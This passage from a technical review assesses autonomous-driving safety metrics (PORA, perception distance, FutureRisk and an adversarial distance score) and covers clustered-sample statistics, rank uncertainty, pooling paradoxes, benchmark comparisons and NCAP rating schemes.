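Using only the highest cell value can also cause dilution. Suppose a pedestrian is certain to be somewhere in the core area, and the prediction represents the pedestrian as occupying one cell. If the network divides the probability equally among four cells, the highest value before the adjustment is 25%. If the prediction is less certain and the network divides the probability equally among 100 cells, the highest value is 1%, although a collision is certain in both cases. Because of the adjustment, the score is also not a collision probability. With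 β = 1, a core-area cell that is certain to remain occupied gets a risk of 0.37 instead of 1.

PORA still seems useful for training. Wang and colleagues trained simulated cars with different risk measures as penalties and counted near misses, defined as a time to collision below 2 seconds. In mixed traffic, cars trained with PORA averaged 0.129 near misses per episode, compared with 0.254 for the best alternative, even though that alternative used the same time-to-collision formula as the near-miss definition. This shows that PORA gives a learning system a good signal, but not that a PORA value of 0.2 means a 20% chance of a crash.

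#### Detection distance

In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measure how far away a vision system can reliably detect an object. They calculate the quality of each detection by multiplying the system's confidence score by how well its outline of the object matches the true one. The Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD) is the greatest distance at which this quality exceeds a chosen level with more than a chosen probability.

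To calculate the PCD, Jiang and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the average quality at each distance. They then look for distances where the variance changes sharply and estimate a separate variance for each stretch between them. The variance therefore affects the PCD directly, but whether more variance raises or lowers it depends on the required probability. In this invented example, average quality falls steadily from 1 at the car to 0 at 100 metres, and the required quality is 0.5.

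| Required probability | PCD with a spread of 0.1 | PCD with a spread of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37 m | 24 m |
| 50% | 50 m | 50 m |
| 10% | 63 m | 76 m |
| Average of the three | 50 m | 50 m |

The required probability works much like the collision-rate threshold H in the one-number model of the distance score. Jiang and colleagues also average the PCD over many thresholds to get a single number. If those thresholds lie evenly on both sides of 50%, the average can lose much of the information about spread that the PCD was meant to capture. Reporting the PCD separately at a high required probability would suit a safety rating better.

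The measure was tested on 1,231 images of a red car and a dummy pedestrian at a test track in Virginia, some taken in artificial rain. It broadly agreed with standard measures of detection accuracy in 11 of 16 experiments. On a rainy night, a system called GLIP had an average PCD of 37.3 metres for the car, compared with 21.5 metres for DyHead, although DyHead did better on all the standard measures. GLIP's quality scores varied less but were also higher, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the lower variation. PCD and the standard measures also ranked the two systems differently for the pedestrian in daylight, but their average PCDs differed by only 10 centimetres.

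#### Time left and time needed

FutureRisk, the time-based score from *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, uses two probability distributions for each nearby road user, one for the safety time the car needs and one for the time of a critical event, such as a collision or a sharp evasive move. The score is high when the event is likely to happen before the safety time has passed.

The starting value for the needed time is reaction time, plus closing speed divided by available braking, plus an allowance for uncertainty. A neural network can then move the median, but only to between half and twice that value. A larger allowance lengthens the needed time and so tends to raise the estimated risk, which makes it a simple safeguard against dilution. But the allowance is fixed for each type of road user, so it does not grow when the tester knows less about a particular car.

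FutureRisk then combines the risks from all nearby road users as 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)…, so two risks of 0.1 give 0.19. Because the total rises with the number of road users, comparisons between cars are valid only in matching traffic.

In tests on simulated accidents, a trajectory with a collision had a higher FutureRisk score than one without in 79.3% of random pairs, compared with 68.5% for the best existing measure. But the score is not the probability of a collision. In one scene, a planner called VAD avoided contact for the full four seconds but came within 3.4 metres of another road user, and it scored 0.975. Another planner, UniAD, collided in the same scene and scored 0.962. That scene accounted for almost all of the difference between the two planners' averages over 15 scenes.

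The researchers also trained a version without information about when critical events happened. It was slightly better at identifying collisions, at 82.1%, but for collision-free trajectories, the correlation between its scores and how sharply the road users had braked or swerved fell from 0.28 to 0.08. A measure can therefore become better at predicting crashes while becoming worse at grading near misses, which is what the distance score is meant to do.

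## Whether the score can rank vehicles fairly

A fair safety ranking has to meet four conditions. Vehicles near the top should cause less harm on real roads than vehicles near the bottom. The order should stay the same under any reasonable version of the test. Behaviour unrelated to safety should not raise a vehicle's rank. And the gap between two vehicles' scores should be larger than the error in measuring it.

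In simulation, the score matched collision rates within each scenario that Ang and Kurniawati tried, but nobody appears to have compared it with crashes on real roads. The score also doesn't measure how severe a collision is. Among the simple braking cars, the one with C = 0.5 hits a pedestrian standing in the lane at 5.9 metres per second and the one with C = 0.875 at 2.9, so the faster impact has about four times the energy. But both cars get a distance of zero if they hit a pedestrian who never leaves the safe path and the tester cuts the path at the collision.

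Several test settings can change the ranking, including where the safe path ends, how far the planner may stray and the collision-rate threshold H. Neither ANU paper reports how a ranking changes with these settings. A test centre could check by computing the ranking under, for example, 24 combinations of settings. If one car ranks above another in 23 of them, the order probably doesn't depend on the settings. If it ranks above the other in only 13, the centre should call the result a tie.

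### Three replies from the researchers

Ang and Kurniawati compare only cars with similar hardware. They say that the tests do not need to be secret and that a test centre can repeat the assessment after every software update.

Limiting comparisons to similar hardware makes sense for a developer who wants to know whether the software improved. It is less helpful to a buyer, who chooses a whole car, or to a pedestrian, who benefits as much from better brakes as from better software. "Similar hardware" is also hard to define. TCP drives with cameras alone, while TF++ also uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Any difference between their scores therefore reflects sensors as well as software, even in identical simulated cars.

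Openness is an advantage over a secret leaderboard, but developers could tune their cars to the published safe paths. A test centre could prevent this by drawing new paths for every assessment. Scores from different dates would then no longer be comparable, but the centre could keep a copy of the old software and run both releases on the new paths. This would be easy in a simulator, though impractical in a crash laboratory.

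Frequent retesting is also useful, provided that the company cannot choose which result to publish. The larger the error in a single score, the more the company could gain by choosing, and that error is probably much larger than the published intervals suggest.

### Why 500 pairs are not 500 observations

Cai Huang and Kurniawati report narrow intervals for the machine-learning controller, ±0.08 metres with generated safe paths and ±0.18 metres with real ones. These intervals are based on 500 pairs of trajectories but only five safe paths. If a pedestrian on one path passes close in front of the car, all 100 distances for that path will tend to be short, so the later distances add little information to the first few.

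Statisticians measure this overlap with the within-group correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. For N observations in equal groups of m, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision is

N_eff = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.5, the 500 pairs carry as much information as 500 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 500 / 50.5, or about 10, independent observations. The error grows by a factor of √50.5, or about 7.1. If the published intervals treat the pairs as independent, ±0.08 metres becomes ±0.57 and ±0.18 becomes ±1.28. Even these intervals are too narrow, because five paths are too few to estimate the variation between paths well. The usual small-sample correction widens them to about ±0.8 and ±1.8 metres.

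The true correlation is unknown because the paper does not give results for each path, but 0.5 is plausible. For the generated paths, a correlation of 0.5 would mean that the path averages have a standard deviation of 0.64 metres and that individual distances vary by the same amount around those averages. The paper does not mention any adjustment for grouping.

The next table shows how many independent observations 500 pairs are worth under different designs.

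| Safe paths × colliding trajectories per path | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 100 (2021 paper) | 46 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 × 50 (2024 paper) | 85 | 20 | 11 |
| 100 × 5 | 357 | 167 | 109 |

Using more safe paths would therefore help far more than adding trajectories to the same five. Cai Huang and Kurniawati needed about 5.5 seconds to generate one safe path, so generating another 95 would take less than nine minutes.

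The collision rates have the same weakness. The controller had no collisions on its five safe paths, which is strong evidence of a low collision rate if every run is independent. But if the path alone determines whether there is a collision, the result is consistent with collisions on up to 45% of similar paths. The 2024 collision rates are more reliable because they use 100 paths with 50 runs each. At ρ = 0.5, those 5,000 runs give as much information as about 196 independent runs, roughly ten times the equivalent number for the scores they were meant to check.

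#### When the same paths help

The larger error applies to claims about pedestrian crossings in general. If a regulator defines the test as five particular crossings, the differences between them are not sampling error, and the narrow interval is correct for that test.

Using the same paths for every car also makes comparisons more precise, because a path that is hard for one car is usually hard for the others. The distances below are invented averages for two releases of one system.

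| Safe path | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old release | 1.0 m | 2.0 m | 3.0 m | 4.0 m | 5.0 m | 3.0 m |
| New release | 1.3 m | 2.2 m | 3.4 m | 4.1 m | 5.5 m | 3.3 m |
| Difference | 0.3 m | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | 0.1 m | 0.5 m | 0.3 m |

The new release is better on all five paths, by an average of 0.3 ± 0.2 metres, so a tester who analyses the differences can tell the releases apart even with so few paths. Comparing the two averages separately would not reveal the difference, because each has a 95% interval of about ±2 metres.

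Cai Huang and Kurniawati note that reusing safe paths reduces the variance of the score, but part of that reduction comes from never testing the car on other paths. A developer who reuses the same five paths for a year may end up with software that handles those five better than others.

If a company can choose which result to report, drawing new paths for every run lets it raise its score by repeating the test. With the generated paths and ρ = 0.5, one score has a standard error of about 0.29 metres. The best of 20 scores would then be about 0.54 metres too high on average, even if the car stayed the same. An official test should therefore register the software version beforehand and count every run.

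### How certain a rank is

A ranking doesn't show the size of the gaps, so the car in second place may be almost level with the first or far behind it. A confidence interval for a rank shows which places a car could plausibly hold. The tester finds it by comparing every pair of cars, then counting how many are clearly better than the car in question and how many are clearly worse. If there are four cars, and one is clearly better than that car and one is clearly worse, it could be second or third.

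Four cars make six pairs, so the tester has to be stricter than in a single comparison. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false difference, the chance of at least one could be as high as 30%. Dividing the 5% by six keeps the overall chance at 5% or below. Two scores then have to differ by about 2.64 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to count as different.

The scores below are invented, and the errors follow a normal distribution. Each of the last three columns assumes a different standard error for the difference between two cars.

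| Car | Score | Rank if the error is 0.035 m | Rank if it is 0.20 m | Rank if it is 0.25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 m | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| B | 3.6 m | 2 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| C | 3.4 m | 3 | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| D | 2.0 m | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The third and fifth columns differ by a factor of about seven, the same as the correction for five safe paths at ρ = 0.5. Ignoring the grouping gives a complete ranking, whereas allowing for it shows only that D is worse than the others. At an error of 0.20 metres, A is clearly better than C, but B is not clearly better or worse than either. A simple list can't express this, so the tester should publish the ranges.

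### How pooling can reverse an order

A buyer would probably want a single score for the whole car, but combining scenarios into one score can rank the worse car first. In this invented example, car A has more room than car B in both scenarios.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 2.0 m (400 trajectories) | 1.8 m (100 trajectories) |
| Lane merging | 6.0 m (100 trajectories) | 5.5 m (400 trajectories) |
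| Average of all 500 trajectories | 2.8 m | 4.8 m |
| Average of the two scenarios | 4.0 m | 3.65 m |

The average over all 500 trajectories favours B because most of B's trajectories come from lane merging, where distances are longer. This is Simpson's paradox, and it could easily arise in practice if A is so hard to hit while merging that the planner finds few collisions there.

Fixing the number of trajectories in each scenario solves this problem but doesn't settle how much each scenario should count. Suppose car C scores 3 metres at the crossing and 5 metres when merging, while car D scores 1 and 8. D scores higher overall whenever merging counts for more than 40% of the total, although a pedestrian at the crossing needs to stray only 1 metre to be hit by D. Ang and Kurniawati avoid the issue by ranking the systems separately in each scenario.

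Insurers have a natural way to set the weights. Di Lillo, Triscari and colleagues (2024), in *Performance assessment of ADAS in a representative subset of critical traffic situations*, describe a test by the reinsurance company Swiss Re and Stanford University of thirteen vehicles with automatic emergency braking. They chose scenarios by how often they occur in accident records and how much harm they cause. Their frequency score is

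1 − P(accident | this vehicle) / P(accident | vehicle without assistance)

Suppose one scenario accounts for 80% of accidents and another for 20%. A car that prevents half of the first kind and 90% of the second scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 58%. A buyer can understand that number, but not an average of 4 metres over two unrelated scenarios. A second score estimates how much the car reduces the energy of the remaining impacts.

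Outsiders cannot check this approach's weights, which come from Swiss Re's own data and model. The lidar maker Luminar also funded the study, and a prototype that relied only on lidar did better than the production cars in most scenarios. Di Lillo and colleagues state that Luminar had no part in the design or analysis. A public rating would still need published weights, because whoever chooses them can influence the ranking.

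Choosing good weights also requires evidence about ordinary driving. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) recommends long, representative drives, with a statistical analysis of how well they reflect real conditions, and a separate qualitative study of rare critical situations. The distance score belongs to the study of critical situations and cannot replace the representative drives.

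### Whether slow driving buys a high score

The most cautious simple car from the 2021 experiments starts braking 11.4 metres from the pedestrian and stops 1.5 metres short. If it approached at half the speed and began braking at the same point, it would stop in 2.5 metres, 8.9 metres short of the pedestrian. So a car can score much higher by driving slowly.

Slower driving deserves part of that reward, because a slower car has more time to react and does less damage. NEAT's caution on the wet road lowered its collision rate as well as raising its score. But the score ignores the drawbacks of driving slowly. The pedestrian scenario has no passengers who are in a hurry and no car behind that might hit a slow one. A developer could make the software slow down sharply whenever it recognised a lone pedestrian beside an empty road, and the car would rise in the ranking without becoming any better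 at driving in traffic.

#### The NAVSIM and Bench2Drive comparison

Results from two driving benchmarks appear at first to show how excessive caution affects a ranking. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for systems tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. NAVSIM is an open-loop test, which scores a four-second planned path while other road users follow their recorded movements, whatever the car does. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test, in which the car drives whole routes and the surrounding traffic reacts to it.

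Eight systems had complete results. SafeDrive had the best NAVSIM scores for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area and keeping a safe time to collision. It came third in NAVSIM's overall score but fifth in Bench2Drive's Driving Score.

The next table gives the Spearman correlation between each NAVSIM score and the Driving Score. This correlation compares only the order of the systems, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. The last column gives the correlation recalculated from the published scores with SafeDrive left out.

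| NAVSIM score | All eight systems | Without SafeDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Progress along the route | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that progress predicts the Driving Score better than any single safety score does. This finding depends on one system, because staying on the drivable area predicts slightly better than progress when SafeDrive is left out. With only eight systems, a rough 95% interval for the correlation of 0.45 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. The collision scores range only from 97.8 to 99.5, so tiny differences can change their order.

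The study attributes SafeDrive's fall to penalties for slow driving and running out of time, caused by its caution. The study's figures do not fit this explanation well. SafeDrive had the third-highest progress score of the eight, at 84.3. VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt made less progress (82.3 and 81.8) but had higher Driving Scores (76.15 and 73.86, compared with 66.77 for SafeDrive). The study also mainly used a version of the Bench2Drive rules that excludes slow driving from the Driving Score and relaxes the time limit.

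Other explanations seem at least as likely. Small errors can build up over a whole route, which a four-second test would miss, as Wang and colleagues also suggest. Different versions of some systems may have been tested on the two benchmarks. The same model's Driving Score can also vary by about 5 points between runs by chance.

The distance score avoids one weakness of NAVSIM because both the car and the adversary react during the test. But like SafeDrive's safety scores, it covers a short encounter, and a wide margin there does not guarantee good driving over a whole route. Because the Driving Score also rewards progress, the study supports the claim that safety and overall performance can produce different rankings more strongly than the claim that caution is bad.

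#### Penalties for slowness

A tester could subtract points for slow driving, but the size of the penalty is hard to justify. Under the stricter Bench2Drive rules, each slow-driving infraction multiplies the score by 0.70, and hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.50. Two slow-driving infractions therefore multiply the score by 0.49, a slightly larger penalty than the one for hitting a pedestrian.

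Reporting speed separately is simpler and more honest. The other Bench2Drive rules do this with an efficiency score. The choice of rules changes the Driving Score, which for Hydra-NeXt is 65.89 under the strict rules and 73.86 under the others. For the distance score, the tester could record how long each car takes to get past the pedestrian in plain runs. If one car has a higher score and a shorter time, its lead does not come from crawling. If it has a higher score but a longer time, buyers can decide how much the delay matters.

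### How far safety measures agree

If many safety measures ranked vehicles in the same order, the choice of measure would matter less. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 33 measures published between 1967 and 2022, including time to collision, RSS, MPrISM and collision rate. It applied them, in 51 versions with different settings, to ordinary highway driving and to a set of collisions and near misses. All the data involved one vehicle following another.

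The measures have different units, so Singh and colleagues converted each result into a risk category before calculating an agreement index for every pair, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The average was 0.650, with a standard deviation of 0.262. They conclude that no consensus exists, and that sensible results on some data are weak support for a measure. The average may overstate the agreement between measures based on different ideas, because some pairs are versions of the same measure.

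Disagreement between safety measures is a problem for any new score whose main support is a match with one other measure. The distance score matched collision rates in its own scenarios, but a different measure might have ranked the vehicles in a different order. Two measures can disagree without either being wrong, because they can describe different things. For example, time to collision describes how urgent a situation is, while collision rate describes how often vehicles collide.

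A better test compares each measure with an outcome that does not depend on any of them. Yan and colleagues did this in 2024, using the moment when each simulated crash became unavoidable. They knew what every other vehicle went on to do, so they did not have to predict its behaviour to calculate that moment. Even with this common standard, MPrISM and the PEGASUS metric each came first on a different criterion, so the best measure depends on which errors matter more.

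The comparison also depends on how rare danger is. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of dangerous moments and goes off in 1% of safe ones. About 91% of its alarms are correct if one moment in ten is dangerous, but only about 8% are correct if one in a thousand is. A measure that looks excellent on a dataset full of crashes can therefore be nearly useless in daily traffic. Yan and colleagues report curves for a range of alarm thresholds, including one kind that does not change with the share of dangerous moments.

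In *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) review measures for a European safety-testing project. They warn that measuring danger in individual scenarios does not show that a whole driving system is safe, and they still list validating and combining such measures as open problems. They also treat exposure, the likelihood of meeting a scenario, as a separate quantity. The distance score does not include exposure, so a tester would have to add it before turning scenario scores into a rating.

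### How programmes rate cars in 2026

Consumer programmes handle the same problems mostly through fixed rules. Euro NCAP (2025) gives a car up to 100 points in each of four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. The car's star rating depends on minimum scores in every stage. Ellway, Sandner and colleagues explain in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* that the weakest stage sets the final rating, although some points can move between neighbouring stages.

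This rule prevents much of the trouble with pooling. A car with 95 points in three stages and 40 in the fourth averages 81, but its star rating depends on the 40. The distance score could similarly rate each car by its worst scenario. Car D from the pooling example would then score 1 metre and car C would score 3 metres. But one badly chosen scenario could then decide a car's rating.

Euro NCAP also allows for measurement error in its crash tests. A manufacturer can submit predicted results, which the official test then checks. If a measured value differs from the prediction by no more than 25% of the width of a scoring band, Euro NCAP uses the predicted value. For a band 8 millimetres wide, the tolerance is 2 millimetres. Ellway and colleagues say this avoids disputes caused by variation between tests and between dummies. The tolerance can favour the manufacturer, since a slightly worse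 result does not lose the manufacturer points, but it keeps random scatter from changing a rating.

Even with wide bands, cars with similar scores can get different grades near a boundary. *Safety Grading Scheme for Highway Assisted Driving Technology* (Tough, Grover and Avery) lists earlier Euro NCAP results for 21 cars with assisted driving. A car needed 140 points out of 200 for a grade of "Good" and 120 for "Moderate". The Polestar 2 got a "Good" with 141 points after an over-the-air software update. Two other cars each had 137 points, but one was graded "Good" and the other "Moderate", and the paper does not explain why. The scheme does show that a consumer programme can reassess a car after an update, which is one of the aims of the distance score.

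ASEAN NCAP's *Test Protocol for Basic Driving Assistance* sets out 25 scenarios for cars that help with both steering and speed. Some involve a cow, a wild boar or a motorcycle carrying a child. A car passes a scenario if it meets the safety criteria in two runs, with at most three attempts. If its chance of success in each run is p, its chance of passing is p²(3 − 2p). A car that fails one run in ten would pass 97% of the time, and one that fails one run in three would pass 74% of the time.

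Such a test can catch a car that usually fails but provides little information about rare failures. Hundreds of simulated runs would reveal much more if the simulator is realistic. However, the physical test uses the real car, including its brakes and sensors, on a real road surface. The ASEAN NCAP rules let the manufacturer add information about the test road to the car's map if the manufacturer can show that this does not change safety performance. The concern that manufacturers will adapt their cars to a known test therefore applies to physical programmes too.

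Euro NCAP now adds drives on public roads to its track tests of driver assistance and plans to revise its protocols every three years. But a car's software can change in a week, so a simulated score could fill the gap between official tests, as long as some physical trials confirm that the simulator still matches the car.

#### Crash rates from deployed fleets

Crash rates per mile come closest to measuring real harm, and no simulated score has support like that from Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles.

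The distance driven, however, is still just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million miles without a death, so even a record with no deaths would be only borderline evidence about the death rate. The figures also describe a whole service, including where it operates and how it maintains its cars.

Comparing two fleets is harder than comparing one with human drivers. Suppose each fleet drove 50 million miles, and one had 20 serious crashes and the other 30. Two equally safe fleets would show a gap at least that large about 20% of the time. Pooling miles from different roads can also mislead. Suppose fleet A has 4 crashes per million miles in cities and 1 on motorways, while fleet B has 5 and 1.5. If A does 90% of its driving in cities and B only 10%, their overall rates are 3.7 and 1.85, so B's rate is half of A's even though B is worse on both kinds of road. A fair comparison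 needs the same mix of roads, times and weather for both fleets.

A simulated score is most useful for a company that has not yet put cars on the road, because that company has no crash rate. For the same reason, the score cannot be checked against real crashes.

### What the score could be used for now

The score is most promising for comparing two releases of one driving system. The hardware is the same, the developer can run both releases on the same safe paths, and the score only has to be meaningful within that comparison. If the difference between releases varies from path to path with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the developer would need about 96 paths to estimate the average difference to within 0.1 metres, or about 24 to estimate it to within 0.2 metres. With five colliding trajectories per path, 96 paths require 480 trajectories per release, slightly fewer than the 500 in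 the published tests.

The adversary needs equally good models of both releases. If its model is still fitted to the old software, the new release could seem safer only because the adversary predicts its behavior less well. The developer should also record the collision rate in plain runs, the number of failed attempts and the time each release takes to get past the pedestrian. A release with a higher score and a higher collision rate needs investigation.

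The individual results may be more useful to an engineer than the average. If the new release gains 0.3 metres overall but loses a metre on one path, the engineer can look for the cause in the colliding trajectories for that path. The same method can reveal changes in behaviour between wet and dry roads, as it did with NEAT. A regulator could also use it to choose scenarios for physical tests, without publishing a ranking.

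The evidence does not support using the score in a consumer ranking of cars from different manufacturers. The cars would differ in hardware, the choice of scenarios and weights could decide the order, and the leading systems' scores may be too close to tell apart. An insurer could not set premiums from the score either, because a distance in metres does not give the frequency or cost of crashes. A regulator should not use it as a pass mark for allowing a car on the road until someone has shown which distance corresponds to an acceptable risk, which would require crash data from vehicles with known scores.
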